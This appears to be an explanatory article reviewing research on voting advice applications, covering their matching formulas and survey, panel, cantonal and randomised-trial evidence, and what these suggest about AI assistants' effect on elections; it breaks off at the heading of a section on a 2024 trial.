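# What research on voting advice applications predicts about AI assistants' influence on elections

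## What voting advice applications do and what is being predicted

A voting advice application (VAA) is an online questionnaire that ranks parties or candidates by how closely their policy positions match the user's answers. Civic education agencies, newspapers, broadcasters and universities publish VAAs in the weeks before an election. *Voting Advice Applications* (Garzia, Marschall and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 countries have had at least one. For about twenty years, political scientists have measured whether VAAs change who votes, which party people choose and what they know about the parties.

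Voters can now put the same question to an AI assistant, a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The research on VAAs offers one way to forecast how this will affect votes. If software that matches voters to parties has moved votes by a known amount, software that does a similar job should move them by a comparable amount. The accuracy of that forecast depends on how similar the two jobs are, and so on what exactly a VAA does.

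The oldest voting advice application, the Dutch StemWijzer, began in 1989 as a booklet that voters could buy. It contained 60 quotations from election platforms and a scoring table for working out which party they agreed with most, according to *About the StemWijzer* by ProDemos, the Dutch foundation that makes it. A floppy-disk edition followed in 1991 and a website, which 6,500 people used, in 1998. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) launched the Wahl-O-Mat, modelled on the StemWijzer, in 2002. Voters completed the StemWijzer more than 8 million times before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, according to ProDemos' annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). The number of people is lower, because one person can fill in the questionnaire several times.

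### How an application computes a match

Editors start choosing statements months before the election. The StemWijzer's editors read party platforms, voter polls and the news, draft 60 to 70 statements and send them to the parties, who answer "agree", "disagree" or "neither" and explain why. The editors then keep 30. According to StemWijzer's *Frequently asked questions*, they give priority to statements on which the parties clearly differ and drop those that too many parties support. ProDemos' *StemWijzer voor de Tweede Kamerverkiezing gelanceerd* (2025) gives as examples that year's proposals to abolish tax relief on mortgage interest and to make illegal residence a crime. The Wahl-O-Mat's statements come from an editorial group of 10 to 25 young people working with political scientists and other specialists. They begin with about 100 and end with 38, after a statistical check that each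 one separates the parties well enough, according to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, whose researchers take part. Because editors select for disagreement, users mainly see issues on which the parties differ, which is relevant to the applications' effect on turnout.

Next, somebody has to place each party on each statement. In the Netherlands and Germany the parties do it themselves, and the StemWijzer's editors check the answers against the platforms. The Swiss application smartvote, which ranks individual candidates, requires candidates to answer every question if they want to appear in the results. Elsewhere experts read the party's texts and assign a position. Vox Pop Labs, which prepared the application Wahl-Navi, told its coders to choose the strong answer at the end of the scale when a party takes a clear stand without conditions, and the milder one when it attaches conditions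 or addresses only part of the statement.

The user then answers the same statements. Some applications offer three options and others a five-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". Users can usually skip a statement, which removes it from the calculation, or mark it as important, which typically doubles its weight.

In an invented example of the arithmetic, a user responds to four statements on a five-point scale, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement), and the application compares the answers with the positions of two parties.

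| Statement | User | Party A | Party B | Distance to A | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 3 | 9 |

The largest possible distance on one statement is 4, from one end of the scale to the other, so on four statements it is 16. The match is whatever part of that maximum the user and the party have not used up:

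match = 100 × (1 − sum of distances ÷ largest possible sum)

For party A this gives 100 × (1 − 3/16), or 81%, and for party B 100 × (1 − 9/16), or 44%. This method is called city-block distance because the differences add up like blocks along a street grid. Smartvote's *Methodenbeschreibung* (2026) describes the same steps. Weights apply to both sums, so marking statement 4 as important doubles its distance and its maximum. Party A's score then falls to 80%, and party B's rises to 55% because B agrees exactly with the user on that statement.

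Other formulas give different scores for the same answers. According to *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025), smartvote until recently squared the differences, added them and took the square root. Squaring lowers the score more for one large disagreement than for several small ones, and in the example it gives 78% for A and 28% for B. The StemWijzer gives a point for each identical answer and nothing for a close one. With the example reduced to the StemWijzer's three options, A scores four points out of four and B scores one. The Wahl-O-Mat gives two points for the same answer, one if only one side is neutral and none for opposite answers. Party A ranks first under all these rules, but the order can change when many parties have similar scores. In *The design effects of voting advice applications*, Louwerse and Rosema recalculated the advice given to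 real StemWijzer users and found that it depended strongly on the method.

Finally the user sees a list or bar chart, with the closest party at the head. That is the top-ranked party, and most of the research concerns what happens to it. Matches in practice run lower than 81%: in the worked example with 38 statements in 

bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022), the closest of four invented parties reaches 63% and the most distant 34%. Below the ranking, users can open a comparison that shows statement by statement where they and a party agree, often with the party's own explanation.

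### What researchers expect to change

Most studies test one or more of three outcomes. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz's *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications* defines these as turnout, vote choice and issue knowledge, the ability to say where parties stand. Knowledge comes first causally, since effects on turnout and vote choice depend on users taking in what they have seen.

It is reasonable to expect voters to learn from a VAA because it saves them effort. Reading a dozen party programmes takes days, and one vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who cares only about the result has little reason to do it. A VAA takes a few minutes. But what users learn may differ from what researchers test. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues point out in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* that a VAA mainly shows how close each party is to the user, and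 that many users never open the page with the parties' positions. A user can therefore learn that the Greens are closer to her views than she had thought without learning what they want to do about pensions.

Using a voting advice application should affect vote choice because many people vote at least partly on issues. A voter who wants the party closest to her on policy has a reason to reconsider if the ranking shows that she had the wrong one in mind. The strength of that reason varies, because people also vote on party loyalty, the economy, the competence of leaders and which candidates can win locally, none of which a policy questionnaire covers. The bpb maintains that the Wahl-O-Mat only informs and does not influence the result, and the article *Bundestag election* (2025) supports this with a survey in which over 90% of users already had a general idea of their choice. This is weaker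 support than it seems, because users with a general idea could still be nudged from one party to a similar one.

Advice can also confirm a choice. A wavering Social Democrat who would otherwise have left may stay if the VAA ranks her party first. The older studies most often measure vote switching, meaning any change of party between two points in time, and by that measure she appears unaffected. A VAA could therefore persuade some users to switch and others to stay, moving many votes towards the advice without changing the rate of switching.

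There are two arguments that voting advice applications increase turnout. They make it easier to get informed, which reduces the effort of voting, and a ranking with a clear winner shows users that their choice makes a difference. The second argument applies only when the parties' match scores are well separated. A user whose five best matches lie within a few points of each other could reasonably conclude that it hardly matters which of them is elected. The StemWijzer deals with near-ties by offering three to five extra statements when the leading parties lie within 5% of each other.

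Timing matters for all three outcomes. Germann and colleagues expected any effect to shrink between the results page and the polling station, because people forget and other campaign news crowds out what they remember. A measurement taken minutes after use is an upper estimate of the effect on election day, at least for users who do not return to the site.

### What an AI assistant may do with the same question

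A voter might tell an assistant that she worries about rents, wants stricter immigration rules and does not know whom to vote for. The assistant may describe what each party proposes on housing and immigration and leave the comparison to her. It may name a party that matches her views. Or it may argue for a particular party, either because someone instructed it to or because its training gave it a political leaning.

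An AI assistant resembles a VAA when it names the party that matches a user's views. Atkinson and Saproza (2026) tested how close the resemblance is in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* They gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 German election on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, along with how important each issue was to them, and asked which party each person should choose. They also calculated the nearest party for each voter, using a weighted city-block formula and party positions from an expert survey. Gemini picked the same party for just under 70% of the voters. It received the survey answers as numbers, in files of 20 people at a time, so the test shows that the model can do roughly what a VAA does when given the same kind of input. Real users will be vaguer, and their earlier conversations may influence the reply.

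Even in this role, an assistant differs from a VAA in ways that could change the effect. The user, rather than an editor, decides which issues come up. The parties have not approved the positions the assistant attributes to them, and its training data may be older than the campaign. Nobody can recalculate the match by hand, as Wahl-O-Mat users can. A user who distrusts her top-ranked party on a VAA closes the page or reads the party's explanation, whereas with a chatbot she can object and get a reply. Only trials with chatbots can settle whether this makes the advice more persuasive or exposes its weak points.

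An AI assistant that supplies facts serves the same purpose as the explanatory notes under a VAA's ranking. The findings on knowledge should carry over to this role better than the findings on vote choice, because the voter still has to match herself to a party. Trials of this role mostly use a neutral chatbot, one built or instructed to inform voters without favouring any party. An assistant that argues for one side has no counterpart in a VAA, because its party is set before the conversation starts, whereas a VAA's formula matches users to parties based on their answers. VAA research therefore provides no estimate of how large this assistant's effect would be, and the evidence has to come from persuasion experiments.

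A single conversation can include all of these. A voter may ask for facts, then for a recommendation, then for a defence of that recommendation. The defence is advocacy even if the recommendation came from an honest match.

### Three unknowns

The effect of assistants on an election result depends on how many voters they reach, how far each of those voters moves, and whether the movements favour one party. Reach here means the share of voters who use a tool or an assistant for their voting decision, which is much smaller than the share who use it for anything. Leaving turnout aside, the net shift, the change in a party's share of all votes after gains and losses are set against each other, follows from a short formula:

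net shift = reach × (share of users the party gains − share of users it loses)

In a hypothetical election, a fifth of voters consult an assistant and 5% of those change party because of it, so 1% of all voters switch. If 3% of the assistant's users switch to a given party and 2% switch away from it, that party's vote share rises by 0.2 percentage points. If all the switchers move to that party, its share rises by a full point, five times as much, although the assistant reaches and persuades the same number of voters in both cases.

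Research on VAAs is of little use for predicting the reach of assistants, because people seek out VAAs, usually when they are already interested in politics, whereas many voters open apps containing assistants every day for other reasons. It is most useful for predicting how far a user moves, provided the assistant is telling the user which party matches their views. The evidence on direction is mixed. *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (Benesch, Heim and colleagues, 2021) reports that after smartvote spread through Switzerland, voters split their ballots more often but no party seems to have benefited. This is to be expected of a tool that sends different people to different parties, but it is not guaranteed even for VAAs. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026) notes that the designers' choice of questions, weights and formula shapes the advice.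 Assistants add a further risk because a few companies' models answer a very large number of voters. If one of those models leans towards a party, the same lean recurs in every conversation where it has an influence, so the errors do not cancel out.

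## Evidence from surveys, panels and the spread of a Swiss application

Most research on whether VAAs affect voters relies on post-election surveys, which ask a sample of citizens whether they voted, which party they chose and whether they used a VAA during the campaign. Researchers then compare users with non-users. In surveys after the Swiss federal elections of 2007, 2011 and 2015, turnout was 16.9 percentage points higher among people who had used smartvote, as Benesch and colleagues report in *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* But the same researchers found no rise in turnout in cantons that introduced smartvote. Both results can be correct, because the gap between users and non-users is not the same as the effect of the application.

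### Why users vote more than non-users

Self-selection is the bias that arises because people who choose to use a VAA already differ from those who do not. Smartvote's users are more interested in politics and better educated than other Swiss citizens, and such people vote more often with or without an application. The survey gap therefore has two parts:

gap between users and non-users = effect of the application on its users + gap that would have existed without it

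A survey comparing turnout among VAA users and non-users combines any effect of the VAA with existing differences between the two groups. Those differences alone can produce a gap, as an invented electorate of 1,000 citizens shows. Half are interested in politics, and of these 90% vote and 40% use a VAA. Of the uninterested half, 60% vote and 10% use a VAA. Suppose the VAA has no effect on anybody. Its 250 users are 200 interested citizens, of whom 180 vote, and 50 uninterested ones, of whom 30 vote, so turnout among users is 84%. The 750 non-users are 300 interested citizens, of whom 270 vote, and 450 uninterested ones, of whom 270 also vote, so their turnout is 72%. The survey would show a 12-point gap even though the VAA had no effect.

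Researchers usually express such a gap as an odds ratio, the odds of voting among users divided by the odds among non-users. The odds are the share who vote divided by the share who do not, which is 84/16, or 5.25, for users and 72/28, or 2.57, for non-users. The odds ratio is therefore 2.04, where 1 would mean no difference.

If the survey also asked about political interest, a researcher could compare users with equally interested non-users, and in this electorate the gap would disappear. Multiple regression adjusts for several characteristics at once, but only those the survey measured. *Tackling Self-Selection into Treatment and Self-Selection into the Sample Biases* (Pianzola and Ladner, 2011) gives personality and cognitive ability as examples of traits that may lead people both to use VAAs and to make particular political choices.

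Surveys that recruit people on a VAA's own website probably also over-represent enthusiasts, because respondents chose both to use the tool and to answer questions about it. About 40% of the smartvote users who answered such a survey in 2007 said that smartvote had encouraged them to vote. Fivaz and Nadig, who reported the figure, extrapolated it to 150,000 people, or 6% of Swiss voters. Germann and Gemenis (2019), in *Getting out the Vote with Voting Advice Applications*, consider such estimates too high because people are bad at judging the causes of their own behaviour. Dutch data from the 2012 election support this doubt about self-reports. Kamoen and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of voting advice applications on political knowledge and vote choice*, found that what users said about the VAA's influence on their vote did not agree with measures of their behaviour.

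Surveys that ask people whether they consulted an AI assistant before voting have the same two weaknesses. Researchers can't estimate the assistant's effect by comparing users with non-users, or from the share of people who say it influenced them.

### Following the same voters over time

In a panel study, researchers interview the same people more than once and compare each person's answers over time. Constant traits, such as a lifelong sense of civic duty, drop out of the comparison. Klein Kranenburg's *The impact of voting advice applications on party choice* (2015) combined three Dutch election studies with a new panel from the 2015 provincial elections. It found that VAA users were more likely than non-users to have changed party, with odds ratios between 1.33 and 1.62.

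Panel data do not remove the bias from changes that lead people to use a VAA. A voter who falls out with her party in spring may open a VAA in autumn because she needs a new party. She would have switched anyway, but she appears in the panel as a VAA user who switched. This problem is worse when a study compares a person's vote with her vote at the previous election, often four years earlier, because the VAA was online for only a few weeks. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz collected 21 estimates for vote choice, and 16 of them use this comparison. The average odds ratio is 1.58 for those 16 and 1.21 for the five that measure a change within the campaign, and the interval for the five includes 1.

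Kleinnijenhuis and colleagues (2019), in *Genuine effects of vote advice applications on party choice*, tried to separate the effect of the advice from the factors that shaped it. They interviewed Dutch voters three times during the campaigns of 2010 and 2012, analysed the news coverage, and modelled how earlier votes, issue positions and campaign news shaped both the advice and the final choice. In most cases the VAA recommended a party that the user was already likely to vote for, so agreement between advice and vote is weak evidence of influence. Some effect remained after the adjustment, mainly among voters in doubt. One would expect advice to influence these voters, but they are also the most likely to change their minds for reasons that no questionnaire covers.

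### Matching smartvote users with similar non-users

Researchers use matching to try to build a comparison group that resembles the users. Germann and Gemenis applied it to the Swiss federal election of 2007, using data from a post-election telephone survey. Their main analysis covers 3,578 people, 322 of whom had used smartvote.

The researchers first chose the characteristics on which users and non-users should be alike: age, sex, education, student status, party identification, canton, urban or rural residence, two items of political knowledge, turnout in 2003 and participation in past referendums. Political interest was harder to match because the survey asked about it after the election, and smartvote may have raised it. In that case, holding it constant would remove part of the effect they wanted to measure, an error known as post-treatment bias. As a substitute, they used seven activities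 from the previous five years, such as donating to a party, attending a political convention and joining a protest.

They then weighted the non-users to resemble the users, using a method called entropy balancing. If 40% of users and 20% of non-users had a degree, for example, graduates among the non-users would count double and the others three quarters, giving both groups the same share of graduates. The method does this for all the characteristics at once, and for age, education and referendum participation it also equalises the spread and the skew. Turnout was still higher among users than among the reweighted non-users, with an odds ratio of 1.82 and a difference of 7.7 percentage points (95% interval 3.6 to 11.8). The same method gave differences of 8.0 points for 2011 and 8.9 for 2015. Benesch and colleagues found a raw gap of 16.9 points in the same series of surveys, so adjusting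 for measured characteristics removes roughly half of it.

Whether the remaining half is an effect of smartvote depends on how well the listed characteristics capture the motivation to vote. Germann and Gemenis checked this with a placebo test on an outcome that smartvote could not have changed, turnout at the previous cantonal election in 16 cantons where no VAA had been available. People who later used smartvote had voted 8.0 points more often in those elections than people who did not. After reweighting, the difference was −2.8 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is a good sign, but the interval runs from −11.7 to +6.0, so the test could have missed a hidden bias almost as large as the estimated effect.

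In another, less reassuring check, the effect fell by a third when the researchers added variables such as the standard question on political interest or how often people discuss politics. They attribute the drop to post-treatment bias, since smartvote may have increased interest and discussion. It is equally possible that the seven activities measured interest too crudely and that the standard question corrected for some of the remaining self-selection. Because the survey was taken only after the election, the researchers cannot tell which explanation is right.

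Selection models attempt to correct for unmeasured differences too. The economist James Heckman devised the method, and Pianzola and Ladner applied it to smartvote. One equation predicts from known characteristics who uses the application. If the prediction says that somebody was unlikely to use it and she did, something unmeasured must have pushed her towards it. The model represents that push by a correction term

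λ = φ(z) ÷ Φ(z)

where z is her predicted inclination to use the application, and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the normal distribution. A user with a predicted probability of 16% has a λ of about 1.5, and a user with 84% has about 0.3. A second equation then estimates the effect on voting with λ as an additional control.

The correction works if the unmeasured influences follow a normal distribution and, in practice, if some variable affects the use of VAAs without otherwise affecting the vote. Germann and Gemenis doubt that election surveys contain such a variable. Earlier researchers had used gender and left–right position, both of which could plausibly influence turnout directly. Pianzola complained in *Selection biases in Voting Advice Application research* (2014) that hardly anyone had tried to correct for self-selection, and she later co-wrote a randomised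 trial of smartvote. Using a selection model with matching, she estimated an odds ratio of 1.93 for switching party in the 2011 federal election, with an interval from 1.67 to 2.22. The trial, which covered the same application and election, gave 0.76 (0.40 to 1.42). The two samples differed, but the intervals do not overlap, which suggests that the statistical correction left much of the self-selection in place.

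### The pooled estimates and what happens when the design improves

Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz searched for every study that compared VAA users with non-users. From 1,230 papers found by September 2019, they kept 22, which provided 55 estimates from 25 elections in nine countries and covered 73,673 participants. When a study reported several models, they used the one its authors considered best protected against self-selection.

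The pooled odds ratio was 1.87 for turnout (95% interval 1.50 to 2.33) and 1.44 for vote choice, which in these studies means vote switching (95% interval 1.16 to 1.78). These are ratios of odds, not probabilities. If 75% of non-users vote, their odds of voting are 3, and multiplying by 1.87 gives odds of 5.61 for users, or a turnout of about 85%. With the same ratio, turnout among users would be 65% if 50% of non-users voted, and 94% if 90% did.

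A ten-point gain is hard to believe. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz note that in experiments where canvassers visited people at home and asked them to vote, turnout among those reached rose by about 0.8 points in Europe and 2.5 in the United States. Most users spend a few minutes on a VAA. The pooled ratio is also slightly lower than the 2.04 in the invented electorate, where the application had no effect.

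Studies with stronger designs give smaller estimates, as the next table shows. To make the figures comparable, we assume that 75% of non-users vote and that 20% of them change party, though the 20% is only an illustration.

| Design | Odds ratio for turnout [95% interval] | Users who vote, if 75% of non-users do | Odds ratio for vote switching [95% interval] | Users who switch, if 20% of non-users do |
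|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single survey | 2.23 [1.62, 3.06], 15 estimates | 87% | none | none |
| Panel | 2.48 [1.58, 3.90], 3 estimates | 88% | 1.49 [1.39, 1.62], 14 estimates | 27% |
| Matching or selection model | 1.75 [1.02, 3.00], 7 estimates | 84% | 1.95 [1.72, 2.23], 2 estimates | 33% |
| Randomised trial | 1.24 [0.90, 1.72], 5 estimates | 79% | 1.04 [0.87, 1.25], 5 estimates | 21% |
| All designs | 1.87 [1.50, 2.33], 30 estimates | 85% | 1.44 [1.16, 1.78], 21 estimates | 26% |

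In a randomised trial, chance decides who uses a VAA or who is invited to use one, so users' motives cannot explain a difference between the groups. For vote switching, the estimated effect in the trials is close to zero, clearly lower than in the other designs. The top of the trials' interval, 1.25, is below the bottom of the interval for panels. Once Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz accounted for design, the estimates for vote switching varied no more than would be expected by chance.

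The conclusion about turnout must be weaker. An odds ratio of 1.24 corresponds to a gain of four percentage points. The interval runs from a loss of two points to a gain of nine, which includes the 7.7-point gain that Germann and Gemenis found. The trials show that large gains are unlikely, but not that the gain is zero.

The trials may also show smaller effects because they are mostly small and recent. Turnout estimates were lower in small samples and in elections from 2015 on. When Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz included sample size, election date and study design in one model, the estimates became imprecise, but observational studies still showed larger effects. They found no signs that unfavourable results had gone unpublished. However, a few studies carry most of the weight in the averages. For turnout, multi-election studies by Garzia and his co-authors carry 64%. For vote choice, a panel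 study by Andreadis and Wall carries 54% and one by Klein Kranenburg carries 35%. The pooled figure of 1.44 for vote choice therefore comes largely from panels and shares their weakness.

Germann and Gemenis object to treating trials as conclusive. Where a fifth or more of the electorate uses a VAA anyway, many people in the control group will use it too, and many of those invited will ignore the invitation, so the two groups will behave much alike. Trials also measure the effect on people who use a VAA only because somebody asked them to, who may respond differently from those who seek it out. These are good reasons to expect imprecise trials and to generalise from them cautiously, but they do not make the surveys less biased.

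Knowledge is the least studied outcome. The pooled partial correlation between using a VAA and knowing the parties' positions is 0.09, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18. A partial correlation measures how closely two things are related after adjusting for other variables, on a scale from −1 to 1. This means VAA use accounts for less than 1% of the variation in knowledge that the other variables leave unexplained. Only four studies contribute to the estimate, and the largest, from the Netherlands, found a slightly negative relationship. The pattern by study design differs from the one for votes, as the only randomised trial among the four found a correlation of 0.13, which is above the average. Self-selection is therefore a poor explanation for the link with knowledge, although one trial is weak evidence for a general claim.

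### What happened when smartvote reached the cantons

Researchers can compare places with and without an application instead of comparing people. This lets them use official results, which do not depend on respondents' memory or honesty. That matters for the Swiss election survey, in which 69% of respondents in 2007 said they had voted, while actual turnout was 48%.

Municipalities that have a VAA also differ from those that don't. In the Dutch municipal elections of 2014, turnout was lower in the 133 of 380 municipalities that had a local VAA. This doesn't show that VAAs discourage voting, because they were more common in large, diverse cities, where turnout tends to be low. Kleinnijenhuis, van de Pol and colleagues (2017), in *VAAs as sources of volatility and fragmentation*, found that 95% of the most multicultural and urban municipalities had one, compared with 13% of the most homogeneous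 and rural. After adjusting for such differences, they concluded that a VAA raised volatility, the share of council seats that changed party, by 13 points on average.

The study's own coefficients do not support that average. They put the effect of a VAA at 13 points minus 9 points for each ethnic group of equal size. Since a municipality has at least one group, the effect is at most about 4 points. It falls to zero at roughly 1.5 groups and is negative above that, as in 181 of the 380 municipalities. The study also compares municipalities at a single election, so differences the model leaves out could produce the result.

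Benesch and colleagues avoided this problem by following the same cantons over time. Swiss cantons elect their own parliaments, and smartvote reached them in stages. It covered five cantonal elections from 2003 to 2006, ten from 2007 to 2010 and fifteen from 2011 to 2014. By 2015–2018, 21 cantons had smartvote or an equivalent. The researchers collected official results for 135 elections in 23 cantons between 1995 and 2018, leaving out three cantons that hold their elections in open assemblies.

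Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in cantons that introduced smartvote with the change over the same period in cantons that did not. Suppose turnout fell from 46% to 44% in the adopting cantons and from 45% to 43% in the others. Both fell by two points, so the estimated effect is zero, even though turnout was always higher in the adopting cantons. The comparison removes lasting differences between cantons and changes that affect the whole country. Benesch and colleagues also allowed each canton its own long-term trend and adjusted for events such as the introduction of postal voting or a national referendum on the same day.

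Swiss voters can split their ballot by taking a party's list, striking out candidates and writing in names from other lists. They can also enter a favoured candidate twice. Because smartvote ranks individual candidates regardless of party, one would expect it to encourage splitting. The table gives the estimated effects of introducing smartvote. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least as far from zero as the one shown if smartvote had no effect.

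| Outcome in cantonal elections | Effect in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | +0.1 | 0.92 |
| Ballots that voters modified | +2.0 | 0.06 |
| Votes for candidates from other lists | +2.5 | 0.09 |
| Second votes for the same candidate | +1.9 | 0.16 |
| Votes for incumbents | +0.5 | 0.82 |
| Social Democrats (SP), vote share | −0.1 | 0.91 |
| Christian Democrats (CVP), vote share | +0.3 | 0.47 |
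| Free Democrats (FDP), vote share | +0.1 | 0.92 |
| Swiss People's Party (SVP), vote share | −1.3 | 0.24 |
| All other parties, vote share | +1.1 | 0.50 |

Turnout did not change, but voters split their ballots more, choosing more candidates from outside the party whose list they had taken. Apart from smartvote's effect, such votes made up about a fifth of the total on average, so the 2.5-point increase is noticeable. The evidence for it is only moderately strong. All the estimates for ballot splitting are positive, and treating earlier trends differently gave an increase of 3.4 points. A newer estimator, designed for reforms introduced in stages, gave 5.6 to 6.6 points, but these estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero.

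No party clearly gained from the increase in vote splitting. The FDP, for example, gained 2.3 points in votes that people added to other parties' ballots but lost 4.3 points in votes from its own unmodified ballots, and its overall share barely moved. Survey data from federal elections indicate that voters of the four large parties exchange votes in several directions. They also show that smartvote users give a larger share of their split votes to smaller parties than non-users do, as expected, since smartvote lists every candidate on equal terms. The only sign of this in the official results is a gain of 1.1 points for all other parties combined, which is too uncertain to count as a finding.

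The Swiss study's estimate of the effect on turnout is close to zero, with a standard error of 0.65 points and a 95% interval of about −1.3 to +1.4. The number of recommendations that smartvote issued in cantonal elections equalled 16% to 18% of voters, counting repeat users more than once. If 17% of all eligible citizens used smartvote and it caused the whole survey gap of 16.9 points, turnout would have risen by 2.9 points, which is outside the interval. If the true effect on users were the 7.7 points estimated by matching, the rise would be 1.3 points, just inside it. But if the 17% refers to people who cast a ballot, only about 7% of eligible citizens used smartvote, since average turnout was 43%, and even the full survey gap would add just 1.2 points. The study is therefore strong evidence against a large effect on national turnout, but much weaker evidence about the effect on each user.

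It also rests on the assumption that turnout in adopting and non-adopting cantons would have moved in parallel without smartvote. Benesch and colleagues found no sign of diverging trends beforehand, except in second votes for the same candidate, but they had few elections to check. Smartvote was also available everywhere for federal elections from 2003, so some voters in the comparison cantons already knew it. Such comparisons are even harder to make for AI assistants, because they became available to whole countries at once.

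Both the Swiss and Dutch studies use official results, but the Swiss one is better evidence of the net shift between parties because only it compares the same places before and after the application arrived. But its confidence intervals are wide. The 95% interval for the SVP runs from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of about 1.0, and a shift of one or two points can decide which parties form a government. Benesch and colleagues add that Switzerland's many parties may have diluted any effect, and that a VAA could change the result of an election in countries with fewer parties.

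## Trials that invited random voters to use an application

Researchers cannot control who uses a public website, but they can randomize invitations. In an encouragement trial, they invite a random half of the participants to use a voting advice application (VAA) and do not invite the rest. After the election, they compare everyone they invited with everyone they did not, including people who ignored the invitation and people who found a VAA on their own. Dropping either group would reintroduce self-selection. If the invited and uninvited participants differ by more than chance can explain, the invitation caused the difference.

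### From an invitation to an effect on users

Statisticians call this difference the intention-to-treat effect. It understates what a VAA does to its users, because an invitation changes the behaviour of only some people. Some participants would use a VAA anyway and others never will. The invitation matters for the compliers, who use a VAA because the researchers invited them and would not have done so otherwise. Their share of the sample equals the difference in use between the two halves, which gives the complier effect:

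complier effect = effect of being invited ÷ (share using a VAA among the invited − share using one among the others)

Germann and colleagues report that in a German trial, 65% of the invited participants and 29% of the others used a VAA. Thirty-six in every 100 participants were therefore compliers, people who would use a VAA if invited but not otherwise. If the invitation raised turnout by one point, the one extra voter per 100 people was a complier, so turnout among compliers rose by 1/36, or 2.8 points. In a Swiss trial, 83% of the invited participants and 69% of the others used the application. Only 14 in every 100 were compliers, so the same one-point effect would mean a rise of 7.1 points among them.

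The formula is valid only if the invitation doesn't lead anyone to avoid using a VAA, which is easy to believe. The invitation must also affect voting only by getting people to use the VAA. This is less certain for turnout, since a message about the coming election may itself remind people to vote.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies chance error, as the table shows for five trials. It gives rough 95% margins of error for an effect on turnout, in percentage points, assuming that 75% of people vote and that the researchers make no statistical adjustments.

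| Trial | Participants | Invited who used a VAA | Others who used one | One point from invitation means, among compliers | Margin for invitation | Margin for compliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland 2011 | 1,789 | 83% | 69% | 7.1 | ±4.0 | ±29 |
| Italy 2013 | 908 | 96% | 0% | 1.0 | ±5.6 | ±5.9 |
| Germany 2017 | about 1,000 | 65% | 29% | 2.8 | ±5.4 | ±15 |
| Switzerland 2023 | 2,573 | 51% | 21% | 3.3 | ±3.6 | ±12 |
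| Germany, Italy and France 2024 | 6,501 | 40% | about 0% | 2.5 | ±2.1 | ±5.3 |

The Italian trial had a seventh as many participants as the 2024 trial, but it measured the effect on compliers (people who use the VAA only if invited) almost as precisely, because nearly everyone invited used the VAA and nobody else could. The Swiss trial of 2011 could have missed a 25-point effect on compliers, so a finding of "no significant effect" from a trial like that is compatible with almost any effect the surveys have suggested.

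### The trials up to 2017

Germann and colleagues credit this trial design to Kristjan Vassil, who tried it on Estonian university students before the 2009 European election. According to Garzia, Trechsel and De Angelis (2017), in *Voting Advice Applications and Electoral Participation*, the effects on turnout were very weak, and little can be concluded about the wider public from a sample of students. Enyedi ran a trial before the 2010 Hungarian parliamentary election, but some of the control group also used the voting advice application. He also had to ask participants which party it had recommended, and they may have misremembered. Later reviews describe his results as null or mixed.

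Mahéo-Le Luel (2016), in *Addressing Political Inequality*, tested the application Vote Compass before the Quebec provincial election of 2014. Garzia and colleagues note that she recruited in a low-income neighbourhood of Montreal. She found no significant effect on turnout or on party preferences on election day. In the short term, older and politically uninterested participants changed party more often than similar people in the control group, while people in their thirties and the politically interested changed less often. Participants' votes did not depend on whether the advice confirmed or contradicted their first preference.

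The Swiss trial of 2011 used a finer measure, the propensity to vote for each party, which is usually a rating from 0 to 10 of how likely a person is ever to vote for it. Pianzola, Trechsel and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Voting Advice Applications (VAAs) on Political Preferences*, recruited about 2,000 university students, emailed a random group of them a personal login for smartvote, and asked the students for their ratings before and after the federal election. Among compliers, the students who used smartvote because they were invited, the rating of the favourite party rose, and most students whose top rating changed kept the same favourite. Compliers were also more likely to end up with several highly rated parties instead of one. The published article, *Impact of Personalized Information on Vote Intention* (2019), reports both effects.

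These results help to explain why the same trial found no increase in switching, since being surer of a first choice makes switching less likely and being more open to alternatives makes it more likely. The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. Because the invitation led only 14 in every 100 students to use the application, only a large estimate can reach statistical significance, so the significant estimates are probably too large.

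In *Do online voter guides empower citizens?* (2020), Munzert, Barberá and colleagues reported a trial for the 2017 German federal election. They linked the survey answers of more than 1,000 Germans to records of their online activity, so they could check who had complied with the invitation without relying on participants' memory. They found no effect on turnout or vote choice, but participants learned more about the parties' positions. The turnout result is weak evidence because the margin for compliers was about 15 points.

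Of these trials, only the Italian one reported a sizeable gain in turnout. Few public VAAs existed in Italy, so Garzia and colleagues built their own, with 30 statements and 14 parties, and opened it only to the people they invited. They interviewed 908 people in January 2013 and invited 454 of them on 15 February, nine days before the parliamentary election. Of those invited, 434 completed the questionnaire. After the election the researchers gave each participant a score of 1 for voting after having planned not to, −1 for not voting after having planned to, and 0 for doing as planned.

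VAA users were 10.9 percentage points more likely than the others to have been mobilised in this sense. That figure treats everyone who had not called themselves "very likely" to vote as planning to abstain. When the researchers counted the "fairly likely" as intending voters too, the gain fell to 7.8 points. Either gain is too large to be easily explained by chance. But reported turnout is the same under both codings, so the three-point drop comes only from reclassifying what people said in January. Part of the gain could therefore reflect accidental differences between the two groups' January answers. The invitation to an election questionnaire nine days before the vote may also have reminded people to vote, and participants reported their own turnout.

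### The 2024 trial in Germany, Italy and France

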